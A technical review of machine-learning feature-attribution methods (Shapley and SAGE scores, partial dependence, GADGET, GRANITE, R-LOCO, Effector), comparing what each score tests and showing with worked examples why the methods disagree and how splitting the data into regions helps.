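- "The function ignores it" and "it adds nothing given the other features" coincide if f is the smooth function that generates the outcome, without noise, and the other features never determine feature j.
- "It adds nothing" and "dropping it costs no accuracy" coincide if the kind of model can represent the true distribution of Y given the features, and the loss rewards getting that whole distribution right. Squared error only rewards getting the mean right.
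- "It is independent of the outcome" and "intervening on it changes nothing" coincide if someone assigned the feature's values at random.

If a feature is independent of the other features and adds no information about the outcome beyond what they provide, it is also independent of the outcome. The reverse is false, because a feature can be independent of the outcome and still add information when combined with the others, as X2 does.

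The first condition is stricter than necessary. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that noise is not a problem if it averages zero and is independent of the features. Redundancy is a more serious obstacle, because a function can use two features that are exact copies of each other, even though neither adds anything once the other is known.

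### Targeted and identified claims

Raskutti and colleagues say that a method targets the claim it is meant to test. It identifies that claim if its score, computed without sampling error, is zero exactly when the claim is true. Many methods manage only one direction:

| Method | Claim it targets | Does the claim imply a zero score? | Does a zero score imply the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Independent of the outcome | Yes | No: Y = X², with X standard normal |
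| Mutual information | Independent of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Refitting without the feature | Dropping it costs no accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | The function ignores it between the baseline and the case | Yes | No: positive and negative slopes can cancel |
| SAGE, conditional | Dropping it costs no accuracy | No: redundant features score above zero | Yes |

Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when the variables are independent. The last row, for conditional SAGE, reverses the pattern in the rows for correlation and Integrated Gradients, because a zero score is much stronger evidence than a positive one. A zero is strong evidence that a feature is irrelevant, since with the best possible predictions no feature's contribution is negative and nothing can cancel.

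Raskutti and colleagues say that partial dependence identifies its claim, but only because they define that claim as a flat average curve. A flat curve doesn't show that the function ignores the feature. In the four-feature model, for example, the curve for X1 is flat even though the function uses X1. Knockoffs guarantee only a limit on the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, so a feature they leave out may still be relevant.

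### Simulations, digits and tumours

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data to see how much the choice of claim matters. Each had 18 features, 12 of them noise, with 50, 500 or 5,000 rows and seven repetitions. They scored the features once with each method, then calculated the share of the total score that went to irrelevant features under each claim, so the same scores could look good under one claim and bad under another. For example, when the outcome depended on the average of two near-copies, permutation importance gave both high scores. That is correct if "irrelevant" means that the function ignores the feature, but wrong if it means that the feature adds nothing.

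A method that could identify a claim in theory did not always give good results in practice. With 500 rows, refitting failed on data where the signal came entirely from interactions, because the boosted trees had not learned the interactions accurately enough. When useful features had near-copies, refitting scored them about as low as pure noise features.

The good results for the spread of partial dependence are misleading in one setting, where the outcome was a sum of products of independent features that average zero, so the true curves are flat. Raskutti and colleagues computed the curves from the true function, which ignores the noise features, so those features scored exactly zero. The useful features scored slightly above zero only because their sample averages were not exactly zero. As shares of the total, these tiny scores look like perfect detection.

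They also explained how a small neural network classified ten images of the digit 0. Saliency maps show the slope of the prediction with respect to each pixel. They were nearly blank for the correctly classified images, because the confidence of each prediction was so high that small changes to a pixel barely affected it. A slope of zero at one point therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the pixel. Integrated Gradients still gave clear scores for these images, because it adds up slopes along the whole path from a baseline to the image.

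In a third study, of 461 breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (362 ductal and 99 lobular), Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods. A random forest predicted the tumour type from 300 molecular features with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin, but the knockoff method detected no information in it beyond that in the other features. One microRNA scored high with knockoffs and the lasso, although its partial dependence curve was nearly flat.

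MinShap, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any set of other features, gave all 300 features a score of zero. These zeros cannot mean that the features are useless, because together they clearly predict the tumour type. The features were highly redundant, with a median correlation of 0.72 between a feature and its closest match.

About 80 percent of the variation among the other eleven methods came from how widely they spread their scores over the features. Only 14 percent came from a contrast that Raskutti and colleagues interpret as one between the information a feature adds beyond the other features and the function's use of that feature. Refitting, which spread its scores widely, was tested on only about 138 tumours, so its spread may be largely random error. Much of the disagreement in this study may therefore have little to do with the five claims.

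### Three objections to Shapley scores

Critics of Shapley scores have found cases where the scores seem to contradict a feature's obvious role.

**A redundant feature gets a positive score.** *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and Y is X3 plus noise. X1 and each noise term have a variance of 1. X1 alone accounts for 1 unit of the variance of Y, X2 for 2 and X3 for 3. Once we know X3, X1 and X2 add nothing. But of the six orders in which the features can be added, X1 comes first in two and adds 1 unit in each, so its Shapley value is 1/3. X2 gets 5/6 and X3 gets 11/6. The two redundant features together receive 39 percent of the total.

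**A feature that decides the prediction can get a score of zero.** *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example model with two features that are each 0 or 1. If x1 = 1, the prediction is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, the prediction is −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. The four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1.

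The average prediction is 3/4. Knowing only x1 raises it to 1, and knowing only x2 raises it to 5/4. This means x1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP score, the average of the two, is zero. The other feature, x2, adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 1/4, although changing x2 could not change this prediction. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models in which the deciding feature scores zero, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the model's output.

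**A feature gets a misleading sign.** This objection concerns suppressor variables, which help a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, 15 percent of patients have diabetes (Y = 1) and blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

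where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes.

Consider a patient with a glucose level of 140 after a breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrate. If we know only the glucose level, diabetes is likely, because the average is 149 with diabetes and 109 without. If we also know about the breakfast, the averages become 165 and 125, and 140 is closer to the healthy one. The probability of diabetes follows from Bayes' rule:

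| What we know | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the breakfast | 15% |
| Only the glucose level | 61% |
| Both | 2% |

The Shapley values, in percentage points, are then:

| Order | Carbohydrate adds | Glucose adds |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate first | 0 | −13 |
| Glucose first | −59 | 46 |
| Average | −30 | 17 |

The score of −30 fairly reflects the evidence, since the large breakfast explains the high glucose. But someone could easily and wrongly conclude from it that carbohydrates protect against diabetes, or that people who eat large breakfasts have diabetes less often. Breakfast size and diabetes are associated here only when we hold glucose fixed. This happens because glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, and knowing its value makes each cause informative about the other.

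In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body-mass index (BMI) increased the risk of diabetes but received negative Shapley values. BMI had a positive score on its own, but its negative contributions in combination with two blood sugar measurements outweighed this.

### Does the choice of game explain the results?

One reply is that these scores depend on the game, the rule that assigns a value to each set of features. This is a good answer for the chain. Zheng and Raskutti's game uses the best possible prediction from each set, but with marginal masking of the correct model, f = x3, the scores of X1 and X2 are exactly zero.

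Switching between marginal and conditional masking doesn't help with the deciding feature, X1, because the two features are independent and both methods give the same score. Baseline masking gives X1 a score of 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), −1/2 if it is (0, 1), and 0 if x1 is 1 in the baseline. SHAP's zero is the average of these scores, so it hides two opposite comparisons. Reporting the pure influence of 1/4 and the full influence of −1/4 separately would reveal them.

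Létoffé and colleagues also attribute the problem to the game and propose a different one. In their game, a set of features has value 1 if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. X1 then scores 1 and X2 scores 0. A feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction.

A score of zero reliably shows that a feature is irrelevant, but the size of a nonzero score can be a poor measure of relevance. In the four-feature model, when x1 = 1 and the tolerance is below 2, only fixing all four features guarantees the prediction, so each feature scores 1/4 regardless of its coefficient.

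Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from both games on eleven datasets, using an overlap score between 0 and 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0 for handwritten digits. Their conclusion that the two rankings have essentially no correlation overstates the result, because three of the eleven datasets had an average overlap of at least 0.5. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

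Marginal masking also produces the misleading sign, because the best model does lower the probability of diabetes as carbohydrate rises. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values instead treat the other features as if someone had set them by hand. A glucose level set by hand contains no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate adds nothing to it and scores zero.

The score for glucose stays at 17, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction, −13. A reader would see a single positive score for a patient whose probability of diabetes is only 2 percent.

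The method also requires the causal graph and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe tested it on 3,000 random linear systems, using an algorithm to infer the graph from the data. The algorithm needs linear relations and non-normal noise, which those systems had but real data often lack.

### A fair division is not a test

Another reply is that Shapley values are meant to divide a total fairly, not to test for irrelevance. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set of features. It does not require a zero score for a feature that adds nothing to all the other features together, or imply that a feature with a zero score adds nothing. X1 in the chain is informative when we know nothing else, so a fair division should give it a share of the total.

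This defends the Shapley value itself against the first two objections, but they still apply to how people use it. Selecting features by their average SHAP or SAGE score can keep redundant ones, and a SHAP score of zero doesn't show that a feature had no influence on a prediction. Exact cancellation requires specific numerical values, but partial cancellation is enough to make an influential feature look minor.

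Zheng and Raskutti accept the distinction. Their method, MinShap, replaces the average contribution with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1 for the chain. MinShap works only if a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to the full set of other features. X1 and X2 in the four-feature model violate this condition, because each adds nothing alone but adds 9 units of explained variance once we know the other. MinShap would discard both. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, it gave every feature zero when the signal consisted only of interactions.

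### Other axioms

Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe three axioms that Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman proposed in 2024 to replace the Shapley axioms. A feature should score zero only if the best prediction does not depend on it, correlation with other features should not affect the score, and in a linear model the score should be the squared coefficient. One measure Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed divides the refitting score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the four-feature model, this gives 9, 9, 1 and 4, so X3 and X4 get their squared coefficients despite their correlation.

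Reyero Lobo and colleagues think the purpose of a score determines whether correlated features, such as the number of rooms and the floor area of a house, should lose relevance because they overlap. They therefore propose only a minimal axiom, that a feature scores zero if and only if it adds nothing given the others. They prove that refitting and permutation importance satisfy this axiom for the best possible model, assuming independent noise and no exact copies. Conditional SAGE does not satisfy it. The guarantee is weaker for a trained model, since permutation importance can be high for two useless features that are nearly identical if the model has learned a difference between them.

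They also state that marginal SAGE satisfies the axiom, but this is only half right, because a relevant feature can score zero. Suppose the four-feature model contained −2·X3 instead of X3. Restoring X3 while X4 is masked would raise the squared error by 4, and restoring it after X4 would lower the error by 4, so X3's marginal SAGE score would be zero. But X3 would still be relevant, because the best model without it would have an error 1.8 higher. X3 would be a suppressor, independent of the outcome but useful together with X4.

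The minimal axiom and cc-Shapley conflict in the breakfast example. The axiom requires a score above zero for carbohydrate because it adds information once we know the glucose level. Martin and Haufe want a score of zero because carbohydrate is independent of diabetes. The right choice depends on who is using the score. A clinic should record what patients ate to interpret its glucose tests correctly, but it has no reason to tell them that a larger breakfast will protect them from diabetes.

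## Why methods disagree, and how splitting the data helps

In the four-feature model f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, correctly calculated scores for the same feature can differ. When x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 and x4 = 0.75, X1's pure influence on the prediction is 0, its SHAP score is 1.5 and its full influence is 3. X4 scores 1.5 with marginal masking, but with conditional masking its pure influence is 2.14 and its full influence is −0.5.

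*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this same model to define the disagreement problem. The definition applies to methods that explain the same target (a single prediction, the variance of the predictions or the model's accuracy) and score the same units (single features, groups or interactions). Two such methods disagree if their scores differ because of how they mask features or how they treat interactions.

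This definition excludes many differences that a user might call disagreement. It excludes differences between scores with different targets, such as a local score and a global one, or mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance. For the same feature of an overfitted model, mean absolute SHAP can be 0.80 while permutation importance is 0. The definition also excludes differences between two trained models and between two noisy estimates of the same score. The claim that masking and interactions are the only sources of disagreement is therefore partly true by definition.

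### What the gap between two scores contains

Suppose two methods use the same masking. The GRANITE paper proves that their scores for feature i then differ by

φ1(i) − φ2(i) = the sum of (w1(S) − w2(S)) · Δ(S) over all sets S of two or more features that contain i

Δ(S) is the interaction component of S for the chosen target. The weight w(S) is 0 for pure influence, 1/|S| for the Shapley value and 1 for full influence. The only interaction component involving X1 is 3·x1·x2. X1's full influence includes all of this component, its SHAP value includes half, and its pure influence includes none. Without interactions, the three scores are equal.

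If two methods treat interactions alike but use different masking, their local scores differ by the score of another function:

δ(x, S) = E[(w(X_rest) − 1) · f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here w is the probability of the replacement values given the features in S, divided by their overall probability in the data. For x4 = 0.75, the replacement X3 = 1 has a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5, so w is 1.64. For X3 = −1, w is 0.36. Averaging over both replacement values gives δ = 0.64, the difference between 2.14 and 1.5. When the features are independent, w is always 1, so δ is 0.

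The two sources are not completely separate. X4 does not interact with any other feature, but its pure and full influence still differ under conditional masking, because the conditional component for X3 and X4 contains their redundancy. The GRANITE paper's table for this model lists 2·x4 + tanh(x4) for both influences, but the paper's own definition gives 2·x4 − 2·x3 for the full influence.

Another theorem relates local and global gaps. If the features are independent, the average squared gap between full and pure local scores, summed over the features, equals the summed gap between the features' total and first-order Sobol indices. In the house price model, both sums are 450. With correlated features, the two sums can differ. For the four-feature model with marginal masking, the local gap is 18, all of it from X1 and X2, but the gap in variances is 26 because the covariance of X3 and X4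 adds 4 for each of them.

### One split for each source

If interactions and dependence cause the disagreement, one can look for parts of the data where they are absent. Each part is a region, and a regional explanation applies the usual method with only the region's cases as the reference population. These are the scores for the same case as before:

| Score | All cases | Cases with X2 = 1 | Cases with X3 = 1 | Cases with both |
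|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, pure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| X1, SHAP | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| X1, full | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X4, pure, marginal | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X4, pure, conditional | 2.14 | 2.14 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X4, full, conditional | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Splitting on X2 turns the flat partial dependence curve for X1 into two lines, with a slope of 3 where X2 is 1 and −3 where it is −1. The interaction between X1 and X2 disappears within each region because the model is 3·X1 + X3 + 2·X4 in one and −3·X1 + X3 + 2·X4 in the other. Splitting on X3 doesn't change the effect of X1, but X3 is then constant within each region, so X4 cannot depend on it. Using both splits gives four regions, and in each the model is a sum of functions of independent features.

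The scores agree after a split because they are all now based on comparisons within a region instead of over all cases. X4 had a score of 1.5 because its value, 0.75, is above its average of 0 over all cases. Among cases with X3 = 1, the average is 1, so 0.75 is low and the score is negative. The regional score does not show which global score was right.

X2 is constant within each of its two regions, so every method gives it a score of zero there. It still determines the sign of X1's slope, but that information is now in the splits that define the regions, so anyone who reads only the regional scores will miss it.

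### How GADGET finds the regions

The formula shows where to split in the four-feature model, but for a trained model an algorithm has to search for the splits. REPID, published in 2022, does this for the partial dependence of one feature at a time, so each feature gets its own set of regions. Herbinger and colleagues generalized REPID in GADGET, introduced in the same paper as PINT. GADGET finds one set of regions for several features and also works with accumulated local effects and SHAP.

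1. Choose the features whose effects the regions should clarify and the features on which the algorithm may split. The two lists can be the same.
2. Compute the local effects of each chosen feature. For partial dependence, these are the individual curves, each centred on its own mean. For accumulated effects they are the slopes within intervals, and for SHAP they are the Shapley values.
3. At each value of the feature, take every row's squared distance from the average effect. Add these up over rows, values and features. The total is the heterogeneity.
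4. For each permitted feature and threshold, divide the rows in two and add the heterogeneity of both parts. Keep the split with the smallest sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 inside each new region, with the averages recomputed there.
6. Stop at a maximum depth, at a minimum number of rows, or when a split would achieve less than a chosen fraction of the previous split's improvement.

A main effect is the same for every row, so it cancels in step 3 and only interactions contribute to the heterogeneity. In the four-feature model, the average squared distance, summed over the features, is 18. GADGET would choose to split on X2, because that reduces the sum to 0. Splitting on X1 at zero reduces it to about 6.5, because the values of X1 differ less within each half. Splitting on X3 or X4 changes nothing.

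Averaging the local effects in a region gives the regional effect curve. If the heterogeneity reaches zero for every feature, the regional curves add up to the model's predictions in that region, apart from a constant. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will reduce the heterogeneity to zero, provided the algorithm is allowed to split on every feature involved in the interactions. Because this can take a very large number of splits, they report the share of the original heterogeneity that the final regions remove, a measure similar to R².

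### Simulations with known regions

GADGET's first test function resembles the four-feature model. The slope of X1 is 3 when X3 is positive and −3 otherwise, and X3 also has its own effect. All features are continuous and independent. A small neural network learned the function from 500 rows, and GADGET with partial dependence made a single split, at X3 = −0.003. The split removed 98.6 percent of the heterogeneity for X1 and 99 percent across all three features.

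To test stability, Herbinger and colleagues correlated X1 with X3 and repeated the experiment 30 times with 1,000 rows. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET split on X3 first. At 0.9, the version with accumulated effects still split on X3 first in every run, but with partial dependence and a neural network, GADGET did so in only 70 percent of the runs and split on X1 first in the rest. This is probably due to extrapolation, since the algorithm then splits on differences between predictions for combinations such as a low X1 with a high X3, for which the network had almost no data. Checking the network's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because its test error was lowest at this correlation.

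In another simulation, the slope of X1 took five different values, depending on four other features arranged like a decision tree. The correct answer is therefore five regions. These are the results for XGBoost over 30 runs:

| Local effect | Median number of regions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 5 | 2–7 |
| Accumulated local effects | 7 | 3–15 |
| SHAP, recomputed after each split | 5 | 2–8 |
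| SHAP, computed once | 2 | 2–7 |

If we compute SHAP scores only once, the splitting usually stops too early, because an interaction between four features contributes only a quarter of its size to the score of X1. Recomputing the scores inside a region reduces it to an interaction between three features, which is easier to detect at the next split, but this takes much more computation.

Spurious interactions also produce splits. When the data included a noisy copy of an interacting feature, GADGET split on the copy in every setting, and sometimes on a feature that had no influence. Restricting the search to the features that PINT flagged prevented this and gave shallower trees that explained the two real interacting features about as well.

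### GRANITE and the choice of what should agree

GADGET reduces the gap between each local effect and its average. GRANITE lets the user name any two explanations with the same target and looks for regions in which they agree. The disagreement in a region is

the average over the region's cases of the sum over features of ℓ(φ1(i) − φ2(i))

where ℓ is, for example, the square. For a global score there is nothing to average over the cases. If the two explanations are individual curves and partial dependence, the result is GADGET's objective. If they are conditional and marginal versions of the same measure, GRANITE looks for regions where the features are nearly independent, which an earlier method, transformation trees, did for one feature at a time.

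GRANITE can also compare groups or pairs of features. Suppose the model is x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 when x3 is at least zero and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 otherwise. Removing every interaction would require many splits, because x2 and x4 are continuous. If the user accepts interactions between two features and only wants to remove those among three or more, one split at x3 = 0 is enough.

The search again builds a tree, with at most 40 candidate intervals per feature and at least 20 rows per region by default. A small penalty per region removes splits that gain too little. The search compares only pure and full influence, because the Shapley weights lie between the two and SHAP matches both once the interactions are gone.

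Before splitting the data, GRANITE takes each feature in turn, replaces its value in each row with the value from every row, and runs the model on the results. For 1,000 rows and ten features, this produces ten million predictions, which every later step reuses. On simple artificial models this stage took at most ten seconds, even with 30 features, but it would take far longer for a large neural network. The memory needed grows with the square of the number of rows.

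### Bicycles and a robot arm

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on the Capital Bikeshare data, using a gradient boosting model with ten features. To reduce the disagreement between individual curves and partial dependence, GRANITE split the data by working day and hour into three regions. In one region, the early hours of working days, every curve is nearly flat, which the average over all cases had hidden. Some disagreement remained because the effect of temperature depends on the hour. When the user allowed pairs of features, one split on working day was enough, and hour and temperature then appeared as a joint surface for each kind of day.

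Conditional and permutation importance disagreed most about the working-day feature. Permutation importance ranked it second, while conditional importance gave it no importance because the weekday and the holiday indicator together determine it. In the regions GRANITE found, both scores are zero. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature remains important because the regions depend on it, although a reader could mistake the zero scores for irrelevance, as with X2.

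They also measured how fast disagreement falls as the tree gets deeper. They chose the regions on training data, measured the disagreement on test data and averaged over five random seeds. The table shows the percentage that remained for the gradient boosting model:

| Methods compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves and partial dependence | 30 | 12 | 4 |
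| Permutation importance and its pure version | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Marginal plot and partial dependence | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

The results for a neural network and a random forest were within six points of these. The search chose the regions without using the test data, so the reductions are not just overfitting.

Drops in disagreement after splitting the data are weaker evidence that the model has a few distinct regimes. A product of two independent features, each spread evenly over a range centred on zero, has no distinct regimes, because its slope changes gradually everywhere. Yet cutting one feature's range into K equal parts leaves only 1/K² of the squared disagreement, which is 25, 6 and 1.6 percent for two, four and eight regions. The disagreement falls because that feature varies less within each region.

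The Kin8nm robot arm data are harder. The eight features are joint angles in a simulation, and the outcome is the distance from the tip of the arm to a target. For a neural network with an R² of 0.9, GRANITE found eight regions, and the slope for one angle was positive, negative or zero depending on the region. Allowing pairwise interactions reduced the number of regions to four. The interaction between the fifth and eighth angles had opposite signs in two of these regions, so it must depend on at least one more feature. In the other two regions, pure and full measures of this pair still disagreed strongly.

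### What splitting costs

Eight features in eight regions give 64 curves, which Herbinger and colleagues call overwhelming. They propose allowing pairs of features to interact, but this replaces some of the curves with surfaces, and they leave open how to choose which pairs or groups to allow. They also treat interactions and dependence between features separately in their experiments. Splitting the data can reduce both at once, as in the four regions of the four-feature model, but they expect that full agreement between methods may take many splits.

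For smooth interactions, an explanation can be poor even when little disagreement remains. Splitting the data into eight regions removes over 98 percent of the disagreement for the product of two features, but the reader gets eight slopes instead of one short formula. A plot of the joint surface or a second-order accumulated effect would be simpler. The GRANITE paper says the method works best when effects change abruptly.

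A search that chooses one split at a time can also miss an interaction. Suppose the model is X1·X2·X3, where X2 and X3 are independently 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the user splits on them to clarify only the effect of X1. The slope of that effect is either 1 or −1. After a split on X2 or X3 alone, both slopes are still equally common in each half. Splitting on both features removes the heterogeneity, but a search that requires each split to reduce it would never make the first one.

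Each region also contains fewer rows, which makes the explanations less precise but does not change the model. Effect curves lose less precision than one might expect, because a centred partial dependence curve is noisy only when there are interactions, and a good split reduces these. In the four-feature model, a single row is enough to find the exact slope for X1 within a region where X2 = 1. Accuracy-based scores are also affected by noise in the outcomes, which splitting does not reduce, and estimates of a conditional distribution inside a small region can be very rough. GRANITE reduces the problem by choosing the regions on a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 rows and then computing the final explanations on all the test data.

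Unstable splits are harder to fix. GADGET's results support using accumulated effects when features are strongly correlated, though that version also tended to create too many regions. Anyone relying on particular regions should refit the model on resampled data and check whether similar splits appear.

### Grouping cases by which features matter

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, also divide the data. They object that SHAP and LIME give credit to features a prediction does not use, and they do not try to make methods agree. In their main example, the model equals x1 + x2 when x6 is zero or less and x3 + x4 otherwise, with independent features spread evenly from −1 to 1. For a case with a negative x6, changing x3 does not change the prediction. But X3 adds x3/2 in the half of the orders where SHAP restores it before X6, and nothing in the rest, so its SHAP score is x3/4.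 The score for X1 is 3·x1/4. If x1 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.9, the unused X3 scores 0.225 and X1 scores 0.15.

This is a problem for someone who wants to know which inputs currently affect the prediction. It is less of a problem for someone who wants what SHAP measures, which is how the case compares with the whole population, including cases where X3 does matter.

R-LOCO first computes the refitting score separately for each row and feature. It then clusters rows with similar lists of scores and gives each row its cluster's average scores. The method needs only a table of inputs and outputs, not access to the model. The clusters have no simple definition such as "working days", although one can train a decision tree to describe them. Each new case joins the cluster whose members have the smallest total distance from it. As written, this rule favours small clusters because it adds the distances instead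 of averaging them.

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three functions that switch between formulas, with 50 runs each. They counted how many of the features in the active formula appeared among each method's top-ranked features, leaving out the features that decide which formula applies:

| Function | R-LOCO | Refitting on all data | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 97% | 50% | 41% | 53% |
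| Curved formulas | 86% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| Products, with two switches | 67% | 50% | 44% | 44% |

R-LOCO reached 100, 100 and 94 percent when given the true regions, so most of its errors come from the clustering. The functions suit the method because each has a few sharp regimes with different active features. On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On California house prices, it was ahead for the top three features, then slightly behind FD-Trees, an earlier splitting method. This test also favours R-LOCO, because it ranks features by their effect on the loss.

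The method fails when the same features matter everywhere but act in opposite directions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of X2 multiplied by the sign of X1, which has the same structure as 3·X1·X2. In the four-feature model, removing either X1 or X2 raises the squared error by 9·x1², whatever X2 is, so the losses do not distinguish the two regimes. Their suggested fix, adding the signed change in the prediction to each row's list, does not separate the regimes here, although they state that it makes them easy to tell apart. The signed change is 3·x1·x2 for both features, so a row with x1 = x2 = 1 and a row with x1 = x2 = −1 have identical lists, even though they belong to different regimes. The slopes for X1, which GADGET uses, are 3 in the first row and −3 in the second.

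## Combining the three into an account of the whole model

A complete account of a model in terms of its features would list every component of its functional ANOVA decomposition. The list would be exact, but for the bicycle model it would have 2,048 components, too many to read. Even a component of three features is hard to draw, because it needs an axis for each feature and a fourth for the prediction. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, obtain both partial dependence curves and SHAP values from one such decomposition. But they argue that a global interpretation is feasible only if the model consists of low-dimensional parts.

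An account short enough to read usually has to leave components out. To measure the cost, suppose someone predicts the model's output from the account alone. If g(x) is that prediction, the coverage of the account is

coverage = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X))

This is the usual R², with the model's predictions in place of the true outcomes. For the four-feature model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the variance is 22:

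| Account | Prediction from the account | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The average prediction | 0 | 0% |
| Marginal plots for X3 and X4 | 3·x3 + 2·x4 + tanh(x4) | 28% |
| Partial dependence curves for X3 and X4 | x3 + 2·x4 | 59% |
| The same curves and the interaction of X1 and X2 | 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4 | 100% |

The partial dependence curves explain 13 of the 22 units of variance, and one interaction explains the other 9. The marginal plots explain less than half as much as the partial dependence curves, because adding them together counts some of the effect twice.

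### What one kind of measurement leaves open

For each kind of measurement, the table gives a different model that would produce exactly the same results as the original for that measurement. When x1 = x2 = −1, x3 = 1 and x4 = 2, the original model predicts 8.

| The reader sees | Another model with the same results | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance: 18, 18, 2 and 16 | 3·X1 + 3·X2 + X3 + 2·X4 | −1 |
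| Partial dependence: flat, flat, x3 and 2·x4 | X3 + 2·X4 | 5 |
| Interaction strength: 9 for X1 and X2, 0 for other pairs | 3·X1·X2 | 3 |
| All of these | −3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4 | 2 |

A reader with only the relevance scores would know that X1 and X2 matter most, but might assume that each raises the prediction by itself. The effect curves alone would suggest that X1 and X2 do nothing. The interaction scores alone would not show the influence of X3 and X4, which account for more than half of the variance.

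Different models can have the same feature relevance, feature effects and interaction strength. The interaction strength here is the numerator of the H-statistic, which squares the interaction and so loses its sign. To distinguish the last model from the original, the reader needs the shape of the interaction, either as a joint surface over X1 and X2 or as a separate curve for X1 at each value of X2.

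*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) introduces heatmaps and network graphs that display relevance and interaction together. A display of this kind that uses unsigned strengths looks the same for 3·X1·X2 and −3·X1·X2. It can help someone choose which surfaces to draw, but it cannot replace them.

### How Effector builds an account

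Effector, the package used in the bicycle example, computes a score for each part of an account. A feature's importance is the spread of its average effect curve, and its heterogeneity is the spread of individual cases' effects around that curve. Both are in the units of the prediction. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that all the curves together account for.

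In the bicycle model, the hour of the day has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. The eleven average curves together account for 70.3 percent of the variance. Effector then looks for ways to split the data into groups so that a feature's curve for each group describes the cases in it better. For the hour, it first separated working days from days off, then split the days off by temperature and the working days by year. This reduced the heterogeneity to 55.

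A split that reduces heterogeneity does not automatically enter the account. It must also raise the coverage by at least 1 percentage point on top of the splits already accepted:

| Curve to split | Gain by itself (points) | Gain after accepted splits (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 18.7 | 18.7 (accepted first) | Accept |
| Temperature | 2.4 | 1.1 | Accept |
| Humidity | 1.6 | 0.3 | Reject |
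| Year | 2.6 | −0.6 | Reject |
| Working day | 5.5 | −4.5 | Reject |

The split for working day would reduce the coverage because the hour's curves already contain the difference between working days and days off. The same happens in the four-feature model. Splitting X1's curve on X2 raises the coverage from 59 to 100 percent. If we also split X2's curve at X1 = 0, we count part of the interaction twice, and the coverage falls to 74 percent.

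Gkolemis and colleagues suggest examining features in order of importance, but this would put X1 and X2 last because their average curves are flat. Selecting splits by coverage avoids this problem.

The accepted splits raised the coverage of the bicycle model to 90.2 percent, so the curves and splits miss 9.8 percent of the variance in the network's predictions. Those predictions have a standard deviation of roughly 173 rentals, because the true counts have a standard deviation of 181 and the network's typical error is about 54. An account that misses 9.8 percent of the variance is therefore typically wrong about the network's prediction by about 54 rentals, which is about as much as the network is wrong about the true count. Gkolemis and colleagues overstate the result when they write that someone who studies the curves and splits "understands 90.2% of the model's behavior".

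An account with high coverage can also be useless for a group of cases. If X2 were 1 in 95 percent of cases instead of half, the same model's partial dependence curve for X1 would have a slope of 2.7, and the effect curves would cover 92 percent of the variance. For the other 5 percent of cases, the true slope is −3, so the account gives the wrong direction. Anyone who reports coverage for the whole population should also report it for the groups that matter.

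### Complexity as an obstacle

A few years before Effector, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three measures of how hard a model is to explain:

- Number of features used: replace a feature's value in a sample of rows with values from other rows, and count the feature if any prediction changes.
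- Interaction strength: the share of the variance in the predictions that the accumulated local effect curves do not reproduce. This is 1 minus their coverage.
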